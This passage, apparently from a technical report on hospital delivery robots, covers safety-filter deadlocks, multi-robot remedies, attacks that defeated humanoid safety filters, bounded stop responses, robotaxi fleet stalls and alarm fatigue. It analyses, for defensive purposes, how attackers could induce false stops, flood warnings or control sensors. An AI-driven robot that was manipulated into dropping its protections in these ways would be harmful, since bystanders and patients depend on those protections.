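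Here H_V and H_h describe how sharply V and h curve at that point, and c is the ratio of their gradients. Roughly, the robot is trapped if sliding along the obstacle would increase V, because its controller works to reduce V and so doesn't start the detour.

In the paper's example, V penalises errors in one direction six times as heavily as errors in the other. At the stuck point, the sideways curvatures are 6 for V and 3 for ch, so the robot is trapped. As written, the condition has to hold in every direction, and it fails in the direction straight into the obstacle, where the curvatures are 1 for V and 3 for ch. That failure doesn't free the robot, because the safety condition already controls movement in that direction. In the simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle got stuck.

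The same thing happens in the disc example if the robot keeps strictly to its line, as a delivery robot might in a corridor. If it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as before, a displacement of 1 cm shrinks to less than 2 mm within a second, and only a push of more than 0.8 m would get the robot round the disc. Making a robot keep strictly to its lane may therefore also make it easier to trap.

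Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out how many such points to expect. With the simpler filter used for the disc, unwanted equilibria occur only at the limit, where h = 0. Changing the gain doesn't remove them. With a gain of 10, the robot would pass (1, 0) at its full 5 m/s but still stop at (2, 0).

For a single bounded obstacle on a flat floor, they found that there is always one more unstable unwanted equilibrium than stable ones, so the total is odd. The original disc has one unstable point and no stable ones. With the stronger sideways correction, it has a stable point at (2, 0) and unstable ones at (2.4, 0.8) and (2.4, −0.8). Tuning can therefore remove the stable points, which trap the robot, but at least one unstable point always remains.

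*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) automates this tuning for robots with linear dynamics. The software adjusts the main controller and the filter together, using simulated journeys to find settings that bring the robot closer to its goal. The approach is attractive because, in simulation, it removed stable unwanted equilibria while keeping the robot in its safe region.

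A filter can also keep a robot moving without making progress. Mestres and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which the robot circles beside an obstacle forever. A monitor that checks only for zero speed would miss this, but the progress timer proposed earlier for frozen robots would catch it. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) warns that a system can misbehave even if it is stable both when the filter intervenes and when it doesn't. It proposes a main controller that satisfies the safety limits by itself, so the filter never has to act.

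### Deadlock among several robots

Two robots can deadlock when each is an obstacle to the other. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses robots that each run their own filter and head straight for a goal. It defines a robot as deadlocked when its filter outputs zero velocity although the robot hasn't reached its goal.

They proved that two robots always deadlock if they face each other on a line and each has its goal beyond the other. At first both drive as planned. Then one filter begins to slow its robot, and later the other does too, until the gap shrinks to the safety margin and both robots stop. Making one robot more assertive doesn't help, because nothing makes either robot move sideways. Three identical robots also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side.

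In a deadlock, the pull towards each robot's goal exactly balances the push from its neighbours:

kᵢ(gᵢ − pᵢ) + ½ Σ μᵢⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ) = 0

Here pᵢ is the position of robot i, gᵢ is its goal and kᵢ is the strength of its pull towards the goal. The sum covers the other robots j, and μᵢⱼ is how strongly the filter pushes robot i away from robot j. This push is zero unless the two are exactly the safety margin apart. The robots therefore deadlock at the smallest distance that is still safe, so a careless attempt to free them can cause a collision.

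The number of possible deadlocks grows quickly with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues found four deadlock arrangements for three robots and 18 for four, taking into account which robot stands where. Their formula for the minimum, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives about two million for ten robots. Nobody could write a separate escape rule for each, so a hospital should try to keep more than two or three robots from meeting.

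These results don't show how often deadlocks happen. The two-robot deadlock requires such exact alignment that the team couldn't reliably produce it with real wheeled robots. They had to start the robots in a deadlock to test the remedy. Three real robots deadlocked on their own, however, and someone had to intervene.

Grover and colleagues' remedy detects when the robots are nearly stationary and away from their goals. It then rotates them around each other at a constant distance until they have swapped places, and lets them drive on. The researchers proved that two robots won't fall back into the deadlock, and extended the method to three. It worked in simulation and on small real robots.

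The rotation needs space. If two hospital robots are 0.6 m wide and keep their centres 0.9 m apart, they sweep out a circle 1.5 m across. That fits in a wide corridor but not in an ordinary doorway. The robots also have to stop rotating if a person steps into the circle, because the proof covers only the robots.

### Ways out and their cost in safety

The main remedies differ in which deadlocks they resolve and in what they cost.

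| Remedy | Works well for | Fails when | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | Pillars, doorways, parked trolleys | Someone keeps moving into the new path | None if the filter stays on |
| Tie-breaking rule | Two robots that meet as equals | The rule leaves every robot waiting for another | None if the filter stays on |
| Priorities | Urgent deliveries | The robot with priority has broken down | None if people always come first |
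| Timeout | Deadlocks that nobody foresaw | The robot repeats the move that got it stuck | Serious if it switches protection off |
| Relaxed constraint | Conflicting limits with no permitted command | The obstacle still blocks the direct route | The robot can enter the safety margin |

Planning ahead addresses the cause of deadlock, because a filter evaluates only the next command and can't account for a detour's later benefit. In the disc example, a planner could send the robot from (0, 0) to (3, 1.5) and then to the goal. Both straight stretches pass 0.34 m outside the disc. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots normally steer with a learned controller, and a planner finds paths for the robots in an area only when some get stuck there. In tests with doorways and corridors, this consistently freed them.

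Robots that meet in a doorway also need to agree on who goes first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such encounters, explains that similar robots with the same information have several equally good solutions. Without a rule for choosing one, they may block each other or repeatedly start and stop. People usually solve this easily because one of them slows down just enough to let the other through.

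*FASTFUNNELS* (2026) describes methods that nudge robots when they begin to slow down and give priority to robots on the right. The priority rule is simple and needs no central computer, but if four robots reach a crossing at once, each has another on its right, so they all wait. Giving priority to the robot with the lowest fleet number avoids this problem because there is always one such robot, but the robots need a working link to exchange their numbers.

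A fixed priority has a similar weakness. If the robot with the urgent dose goes first and breaks down at a doorway, the others may wait for it indefinitely. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses preferences instead. For each pair of robots, the designer sets which one should tend to yield. The preference affects their speeds before they get close, but doesn't fix the order in which they cross.

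Their safety rule allows only one robot's centre at a time in a zone around the crossing. The zone's radius is the shortest of the robots' stopping distances plus a margin d, or v²/(2b) + d for a robot with speed v and braking rate b. Suppose two hospital robots, treated as discs 0.6 m across, approach a right-angled crossing at full speed. Their stopping distance is 0.75 m, and the margin must be more than 0.42 m so that they can stop side by side without touching. The zone therefore reaches about 1.2 m from the centre of the crossing.

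Rostomyan and colleagues derived conditions under which the robots can't all stop permanently before one has cleared the crossing. In their simulations, the coordination also still worked when some robots failed. The proof assumes identical robots in straight corridors and a central controller that receives every robot's position, so a hospital would still need a fallback for a lost network link.

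Their filter also relaxes the constraint by adding an allowance s to the left-hand side of the safety condition and penalising its use. The filter can then always find a command, but relaxing the constraint is, on its own, a bad way to free a stuck robot. Suppose the filter in the disc example minimises ‖u − k(x)‖² + ps². With a penalty p of 100, the robot pushes about 1 cm into the disc and gets stuck there instead. With a penalty of 1, it drives straight through the centre. If the disc stood for a person, the first setting would reduce their protection without solving the deadlock, and the second would let the robot run them over.

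Rostomyan and colleagues compensate by giving the filter a larger safety margin than the robots need. They prove that the allowance can't exceed a certain size, so the robots may enter the extra margin but not the margin they need. The larger margin takes up more space, which is scarce in a hospital corridor. A higher penalty can't always reduce the allowance to zero, because a robot's braking is limited.

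A timeout ends any deadlock that the other remedies miss, but the designer has to decide which rule the robot drops when it expires. It should never be a rule that protects people, because anyone could then switch off the protection by holding the robot in place until the timeout expires. When the hospital robot is caught between the visitor and the trolley, it should drop the planner's rule against abandoning a delivery. A nurse can then take the medicine from the drawer while the wheels stay still.

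If the timeout triggers a nudge, the software should add the nudge to the planned movement before the filter checks that movement. Grover and colleagues warn that small disturbances can breach the safety margin and that the deadlock may return. Filtering the nudge prevents the breach. The robot should also remember which direction it tried, so that it can choose another if it gets stuck again.

### Task requests that defeated humanoid safety filters

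In a deadlock, the filter still keeps people safe. In October 2026, *Not an Accident* showed that filters can also fail to prevent a collision, even if nobody has tampered with the robot. Ordinary task requests through the normal interface could bring a humanoid to a state where its filter no longer prevented a collision during the next task, although each task was safe when performed alone.

Simulations demonstrated this against seven filters, and tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid then demonstrated it in one scenario per filter. Some of the simulated failures could also be deadlocks. Relaxed constraints didn't solve the problem either, since four of the seven filters used them.

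The filters failed when their corrections were too weak, because a moving arm may hit an obstacle before a weak correction turns it away. They also failed when the required correction was too strong, because the motors may be unable to deliver it, which leaves the robot with no permitted command. The right strength depends on the robot's posture, task and surroundings, so a setting that works for one delivery may fail on the next. The filters also checked only the current step, so they could steer the robot into a position with no safe way out.

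The paper's abstract says that its automated tool found three times as many successful attacks as random search, but the introduction gives 1.86 times. The abstract is wrong, since the results list 3,277 successful attacks for the tool and 1,760 for random search, a ratio of 1.86. The text also mentions 35 scenarios, but the results table has 40. The reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% match 40 scenarios with 125 trials each.

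These rates don't show how likely an attack would be in a hospital, because the team chose scenarios it already knew were vulnerable. It also assumed the attacker knew the filter's settings, the room's layout and the robot's next task. The tests on the real robot covered only upper-body movements around a stationary obstacle. According to the paper, manufacturers had not yet built these filters into their humanoids' default configurations, so there is still time to fix them.

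The team's simplest proposed defence is to forbid new tasks from interrupting scheduled ones. This makes it much harder to prepare a dangerous combination, but an urgent dose might have to wait behind a routine delivery. An additional monitor could stop the robot after a collision, but a humanoid would need a stop that doesn't make it fall. The lasting solution would be a filter that looks ahead and keeps a safe way out available, but building one remains an open research problem.

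The hospital robot could get much of the benefit by folding its arm and stopping before each new task. An earlier request would then have little effect on the robot's posture and speed when the next task begins. Authorised staff could still insert an urgent delivery, with a delay of a few seconds. The designer would have to check that the arm can fold safely from wherever the previous task left it. Nobody has yet tested whether stopping and folding the arm first would prevent the attacks.

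## Limiting how strongly, how long and how widely a response acts

No design can prevent every false stop, because anyone can step in front of the hospital robot and some false warnings will sound genuine. But the designer can limit the disruption each one causes by using a bounded response, which is a safety response with set limits on its force, its duration and the number of machines it affects. A prankster who can slow one robot for 20 seconds has much less to gain than one who can halt all ten until a technician arrives.

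### A ladder from normal work to a latched stop

Graceful degradation is easiest to check if the designer defines it as a sequence of steps, with fixed conditions for entering and leaving each one. The distances and times below are examples that a hospital would have to test.

| Step | What puts the robot there | What it may still do | What lets it leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Every check passes | Drive at up to 1.5 m/s and use the arm | Any of the conditions below |
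| Lower speed | A person within 2.5 m, or an unconfirmed warning | All its tasks, driving at no more than 0.3 m/s | Nobody within 3 m for two seconds, and no warning still in force |
| Smaller workspace | A lost network link | Drive slowly to the nearest waiting place, move the arm only above its own body | A stable link for ten seconds |
| No arm movement | A fault in an arm or gripper sensor | Drive slowly with the arm folded | The sensor passes a test and a member of staff confirms it |
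| Hold still | A person within 0.8 m while the wheels are turning, or no safe path | Hold its position under power, speak, call for help | The space stays clear for three seconds |
| Latched stop | The emergency button, a collision, or a fault in a scanner or brake | Keep its radio, screen and drawer lock working | A trained person inspects the robot and resets it on the spot |

The robot can skip steps on the way down. If a child runs out of a doorway, the robot goes straight from normal work to holding still. If several conditions apply at once, it obeys all their limits. An arm fault during a handover is a special case, because the arm first has to finish the exit that the designer chose for that phase.

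The robot slows down when someone is within 2.5 m but speeds up again only when they are more than 3 m away. With a single threshold, a person standing about 2.5 m away would make it speed up and slow down repeatedly.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each reduced mode have an explicit boundary, so that nobody treats it as normal operation with lower performance. Without one, the planner might respond to a broken force sensor by reaching towards the patient more slowly, when it shouldn't be reaching at all.

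### What slowing down achieves

Kinetic energy is ½mv², so a robot at a fifth of its speed has a twenty-fifth of the energy. Its stopping distance is

stopping distance = vt + v² ÷ 2b

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking rate. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², which is twice as hard as in the earlier examples.

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.3 m/s |
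|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 90 J | 3.6 J |
| Distance travelled while reacting | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |
| Distance travelled while braking | 0.375 m | 0.015 m |
| Total stopping distance | 0.675 m | 0.075 m |
| Separation needed from a person, before margins | 1.80 m | 0.56 m |

The last row comes from speed and separation monitoring, one of the methods in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates part of it. The robot has to stay far enough from a person to stop before the two meet. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a formula that, with a constant braking rate, becomes

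separation = u(t + v ÷ b) + vt + v² ÷ 2b + margins

Here u is the person's approach speed, and the margins allow for outstretched arms and measurement errors. Where sensors can't measure u, designers assume 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below that (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*).

When passing a visitor in a corridor with 1.3 m between them, the robot would have to stop if it were moving at full speed, but it can continue at 0.3 m/s. Slowing down early therefore prevents false stops as well as injuries. Going even slower would help much less, because the person's approach accounts for 0.48 m of the 0.56 m.

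Power and force limiting, another method in ISO/TS 15066, permits contact but limits the force and pressure on each part of the body. If the robot hits someone whose back is against a wall, and the robot's bumper absorbs all the energy over 3 cm, the average force is 3,000 newtons at full speed and 120 newtons at 0.3 m/s. The peak force would be higher. Motors that kept pushing would add to it, so the wheels' driving force also needs a limit.

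Bricher and Müller combined the two methods on an industrial arm. When a person came close, the arm slowed instead of stopping, so that any contact would stay within the limits. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. It was a small feasibility study, and Bricher and Müller stress that the system is not certified.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hospital robot, so its rules are only a guide here. Hartmann and colleagues put the standard's reduced speed at 0.25 m/s or less, slightly below the limit in the ladder. A hospital would also need its own force limits, since a patient may be much frailer than a factory worker.

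### How long a stop lasts

Availability, A, is the share of time in which a robot can work:

A = 1 ÷ (1 + rate × recovery time)

For every hour the robot works, the hours it spends stopped equal the rate (stops per hour of operation) multiplied by the recovery time in hours.

The same number of induced stops causes more downtime when each stop lasts longer. If a prankster induces six stops per hour of operation and each lasts 10 seconds, the robot loses one minute for every hour it works, and its availability is about 98%. If each stop needs a 15-minute reset, the robot loses an hour and a half for every hour it works, and its availability is 40%.

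The formula assumes that someone is always free to reset the robot. If one technician looks after all ten robots and somebody keeps stopping them at this rate, the technician can do only four resets an hour. Those four resets give a total of 40 minutes of operation before the robots are stopped again, so the fleet's availability is about 7%.

As with the timeouts for deadlocks, a limit on how long a stop lasts must never switch off a protection for people.

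### When a robot may restart by itself

A 10-second stop requires the robot to restart automatically, which can injure someone still inside the danger zone. A light curtain across an opening detects a person walking through it but not one standing on the far side, so a robot that restarts as soon as the curtain is clear could start moving beside that person. The hospital robot's floor-level scanner could similarly miss a nurse leaning over the drawer. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds a reference to ISO 14118, a standard on preventing unexpected start-up.

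Automatic restart is acceptable for the hospital robot if all these conditions hold:

- The robot made a protective stop for a known reason, and that reason has gone.
- Its sensors cover everywhere it could hurt someone when it starts, including behind it and around the arm.
- The space has been clear for three seconds.
- The robot still has permission for its task.
- It signals that it is about to move, then drives the first metre at no more than 0.3 m/s.

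The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the sensors have a blind spot that a person could fit into, the designer has to add a sensor or require a manual reset. The slow start helps if the sensors have missed someone, because the robot can stop within 7.5 cm once it detects them.

An emergency stop, a collision or a fault in a safety sensor should always lead to a latched stop, because the robot cannot reliably tell that the danger is over.

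### How whole fleets came to a halt

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

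From about 5 p.m., requests came in much faster than usual. Some cars waited at junctions long enough to add to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that were in the area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

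Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. That figure is a poor measure of the harm because it leaves out any crew that waited for a car to drive on. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a city supervisor who described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

The next large stall in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some apparently ran out of charge while they waited, and that clearing them took several hours. Cars that had stopped temporarily then needed towing.

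ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people nearby lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car with no communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, so it is unclear how much the loss of phone service contributed to the gridlock.

One stuck car can also stop those behind it. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes the president of the firefighters' union, who had seen the cars travel in a long line and turn into "paperweights" when the first one couldn't handle a situation.

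A central fault can halt a fleet even faster. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to Reuters (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops and that some passengers were stranded on an expressway. The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

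After the December stall, Waymo added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In January it told the regulator that the stall raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. The July stall made that claim look overconfident, although its cause was different.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how hard it was to raise the problem with this regulator. San Diego's transit agency had warned that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks. Commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because another agency oversees road safety, and they approved Waymo's updated safety plan on 14 August. The Waymo that had to reverse through a barrier in November had been stranded on San Diego's trolley tracks. That month Waymo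 also paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### What an attacker could cause

These stalls were apparently all accidents, and few attackers could cut the power to a third of a city. But each one exposed something that many vehicles depended on at once, which an attacker might be able to disrupt directly.

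| What the vehicles share | What happened by accident | What someone could try on purpose | How to limit the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Requests outran the staff in December | Make many vehicles ask for help at once | A safe action that needs no answer |
| Phone network | Many people lost service in July | Jam the signal in one area | Enough autonomy to reach a waiting place |
| Road space | Stuck cars blocked those behind them | Block the first vehicle in a line | Wider spacing, and no new arrivals in a blocked area |
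| Central software | A suspected system failure in Wuhan | Take over an account that can command the fleet | Commands that reach only a few vehicles at a time |

A remedy can create a new control that affects many robots at once. If somebody falsely marked an area as blacked out, every Waymo there might request fewer checks than it needed, so the marking needs as much protection as a remote stop command.

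California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes another control of this kind, in 2026 rules that let local emergency officials send electronic directives to clear vehicles out of an area. Companies have two minutes to comply, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Ordering cars to leave is better than ordering them to stop, because a false order to leave would usually cause only a detour. Such an order still needs authentication, a defined area and an expiry time.

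In the hospital, one robot's sensors should stop only that robot. No automatic signal should be able to latch more than, say, three robots, and stopping more should require an authenticated supervisor. If one technician resets the robots one at a time and each reset takes 15 minutes, three latched robots lose 90 minutes of work in total, while ten lose 825.

This cap is safe only because every robot keeps its own scanner, bumper and button. A robot that detects a fault in its own scanner should latch even if three others already have. A fire alarm can still reach the whole fleet, because it sends the robots to wait by the wall without latching them.

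A robot that asks for remote help should also have a safe fallback if nobody answers. If ten hospital robots ask at once and the supervisor needs 30 seconds for each, the last one waits five minutes. After 30 seconds without an answer, each robot could go to a waiting place if its path is clear, so a backlog delays deliveries but doesn't fill the corridors. A robot should leave while it still has enough charge to get there, since holding still uses power.

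### Limits on repeated recovery attempts

A robot that recovers automatically may keep trying long after it should have asked for help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a limit on repeated attempts, because each one adds contact, wear, delay and work for staff. For example, if the hospital robot's gripper fails three times to pick up a vial, the robot should leave it in the drawer and call a nurse.

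Such a limit can also help an attacker. If the third protective stop within an hour becomes a latched stop, an attacker who induces six stops per hour of operation can turn every third 10-second stop into a 15-minute one. This reduces availability from 98% to 66%.

It is better for the third stop to start a different kind of recovery. The robot could hold still while a supervisor looks through its camera for a minute and then sends it by another route. Its availability would be about 96%, and a person would know something odd was happening. Repeated faults in the robot itself should still end in a latched stop.

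### Keeping a robot in its weakest mode

An attacker may be able to cause harm just by slowing the robot. At 0.3 m/s, a 300 m delivery takes nearly 17 minutes instead of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If somebody keeps the robot at low speed with repeated false warnings, a dose due in 15 minutes will arrive late, even though the robot was available the whole time by the formula above.

Staff should therefore record how long each robot spends on each step of the ladder, and why. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists long task times and frequent interventions by safety filters among the signs of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event counts as a failure. The hospital robot could alert a supervisor once unconfirmed warnings have slowed it for more than five minutes in an hour. It could then ignore spoken warnings of the same kind for a while if its sensors cover the place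 they describe and find nothing there. It should never ignore a scanner that reports a person, however often that happens.

A reduced mode is an even better target if it weakens a protection. Suppose staff can open the medicine drawer with a shared code whenever the network is down, because the robot can't check their badges. A thief who knows the code has a reason to interrupt the network. The robot should instead keep a recent list of valid badges in its own memory, so that the drawer is just as hard to open when the network is down.

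## Balancing protection against resistance to misuse

To decide how much evidence the hospital robot needs before it responds to a warning, the designer has to compare the harm from a false stop with the harm from a missed hazard.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose the robot receives a warning, and p is the probability that the hazard is real. A false stop costs C_stop, a missed hazard costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping then costs (1 − p)C_stop on average, and continuing costs pC_miss. Stopping is the cheaper choice if

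(1 − p)C_stop < pC_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_stop ÷ (C_stop + C_miss)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold is one half if a missed hazard and a false stop are equally harmful, and 1 in 1,001 if the missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful. A robot that follows the rule may make hundreds of false stops for every real hazard, so a high share of false stops doesn't prove that the design is bad.

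A correct stop is rarely free, however. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which deals with detecting a heart rhythm disorder, gives a more general formula that subtracts the cost of each correct decision from the cost of the corresponding mistake. For a robot, it becomes

threshold = (C_stop − C_drive) ÷ [(C_stop − C_drive) + (C_miss − C_hit)]

C_drive is the cost of correctly driving on, and C_hit is the cost of correctly stopping. Suppose a false stop costs 1, a missed hazard costs 1,000 and correctly driving on costs nothing. If braking prevents only half the harm, a correct stop costs 501, including 1 for the delay, and the probability of a hazard at which the robot should stop doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Brakes that prevent more of the harm would lower this threshold.

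Both formulas need a reliable estimate of p. An alternative is to try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the one that minimizes total loss. This works well for common events, but a hospital's records may contain only two or three real hazards and perhaps no attacks.

### How a flood of false warnings disables protection

An attacker who sends false warnings can lower p, the probability that a warning is true, without touching the robot. If n false warnings arrive for every true one and the robot can't tell them apart, then p = 1 ÷ (n + 1). If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, ignoring the warnings looks rational once n exceeds 1,000.

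If visitors give the robot one genuine spoken warning a month, an attacker needs about 34 false ones a day to make such warnings seem worthless. A hidden loudspeaker could easily produce that many. The rarer the real hazards, the fewer false warnings the attacker needs.

If each false stop does only a tenth as much damage, the attacker needs more than 10,000 false warnings for each true one. That is more than 330 a day, or about one every four minutes around the clock, and staff are much more likely to find the loudspeaker at that rate. The first 1,000 false stops would also do only a tenth as much damage in total.

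Less disruptive stops can therefore improve both protection and resistance to misuse. Raising the threshold for stopping makes misuse harder but weakens protection, and the prompts that made language models distrust audio had the same tradeoff. The hypothetical figures below compare the two approaches for one robot.

| Design | Real hazards missed | False responses in a month | Time lost in a month |
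|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, latched stop with a 10-minute reset | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 10 hours |
| Higher threshold, same stop | 10 in 1,000 | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Low threshold, 20 seconds of delay at reduced speed | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 20 minutes |

The third design is the best if slowing down gives enough protection against the hazard. Slowing down would be the wrong response to a hand caught in the arm.

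The threshold rule also assumes that false warnings arrive at the same rate whatever the robot does. An attacker can wait until the robot has learned to ignore warnings and then exploit that. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" attacker who keeps setting off a computer system's intrusion alarms without damaging anything. The attacker may be trying to get administrators to disable or ignore the alarms before a different attack.

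The robot's software should never respond to recent false warnings by permanently raising a threshold on its own. A person should look for the cause before approving any lasting change, and the change should apply only to the source of the false warnings. For example, even many false shouts should not raise the threshold for the scanner.

### Requiring several sensors to agree

Designers often reduce false stops by making several sensors vote. Suppose three independent sensors each miss 1% of real hazards. The robot then misses

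- 0.01³ = 0.0001% of hazards if any one sensor can stop it
- 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% if two have to agree
- 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% if all three have to agree.

Suppose each sensor also reports a hazard in 1% of checks when the way is clear. The table also shows what happens when an attacker controls one sensor and makes it either report a hazard constantly or stay silent.

| Sensors needed for a stop | Hazards missed, no attack | False stops, no attack | False stops if one sensor always reports a hazard | Hazards missed if one sensor is silent |
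|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0001% | 3% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Two | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2% | 2% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

Requiring two sensors is the only rule here that prevents the attacker from either stopping the robot at will or blocking every stop. But the attacker can still make the robot miss about 67 times as many hazards as before. Someone who controls two of the sensors can cause or prevent a stop at will.

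Requiring every sensor to agree before a machine acts can be fatal, because one sensor that misses a hazard can prevent any response. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, covers a Tesla that hit a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. According to *Savvy* (2024), a review of automated vehicle crashes, the car acted only if its camera and radar agreed. Tesla said that the camera missed the white trailer against a bright sky, and that the radar, which filtered out overhead road signs to prevent false braking, mistook the trailer for one. The car neither warned the driver nor braked.

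The percentages in the table also depend on the sensors failing independently. If steam makes all three miss the same hazard in one case in 1,000, a robot that any one sensor can stop will still miss at least 0.1% of hazards, a thousand times the calculated figure. Adding a fourth sensor that steam also blinds would hardly help.

Sensors do not provide independent evidence when one person can feed them all the same signal. Three microphones near a loudspeaker all pick up the same false warning, so their agreement shows only that there was a sound. Steinberg and Gal warn that someone who compromised an online transcription service could send false warnings to a whole fleet at once. Ten hospital robots might then report the same danger, and a supervisor could easily mistake their reports for independent confirmations.

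Steinberg and Gal also point out that, under safety standards, independent signals count as stronger evidence. The principle is sound, but the designer has to establish that the signals are independent. The trigger table helps because it lists who can cause each signal. All the signals that one person could produce should share one vote. If the threat is a bystander with a loudspeaker, the microphones together get one vote and the floor scanner gets another. If the threat is an intruder in the main computer, all the sensors whose data passes through that computer share one vote.

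Voting can also determine how strongly the robot responds. If a possible obstacle is several metres away, one report could slow the hospital robot and a second from an independent source could stop it. Someone who controls one sensor could then keep the robot slow but would rarely be able to stop it. If the safety scanner detects a person within 0.8 m, the robot should still stop without waiting for a second sensor.

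### How people respond to repeated false alarms

An unsure robot can ask a person. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same threshold to computer security alerts, and also sends analysts very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below it. This catches some real attacks that the threshold alone would miss, but gives the analysts more work.

An attacker can exploit that extra work. *RADAMS* (2021) models attackers who use harmless feints to exhaust operators' attention before or during a real attack. In its example, repeated login attempts set off so many alerts that operators respond too late to a dangerous temperature. In the hospital, someone might keep stopping one robot while an accomplice tries to open the drawer of another.

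When most alarms need no action, people can also become slower to respond to them, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes much of the problem to the fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Operators who experience many false alarms may lose trust in the system.

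The most detailed evidence comes from hospital monitors. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. The team then measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

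| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Modelled response, intensive care | Modelled response, ward | Time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 57.6 min |

The median response time on the ward was 9.8 minutes in the quietest group and 8.3 minutes in the busiest, so typical responses did not slow steadily as the ward got busier. The groups differed in their slowest responses, so a hospital has good reason to check the longest response times to robot alerts as well as the average.

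The study doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delays. Patients with many alarms may also have created more work, and the sample was too small to adjust for this. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as needing no action if staff didn't have to respond to it, even if it was accurate. In intensive care, about 76% of the alarms were accurate, but only 13% needed action. A robot could tire staff in the same way by calling them whenever it correctly stops for a visitor who then walks on.

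The decline is also uneven. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe alarms within 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second to the median confirmation time for severe alarms, but only about five for less severe alarms. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered most important. The study could not determine which alarms were false.

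The effect on drivers is less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned not to rely on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

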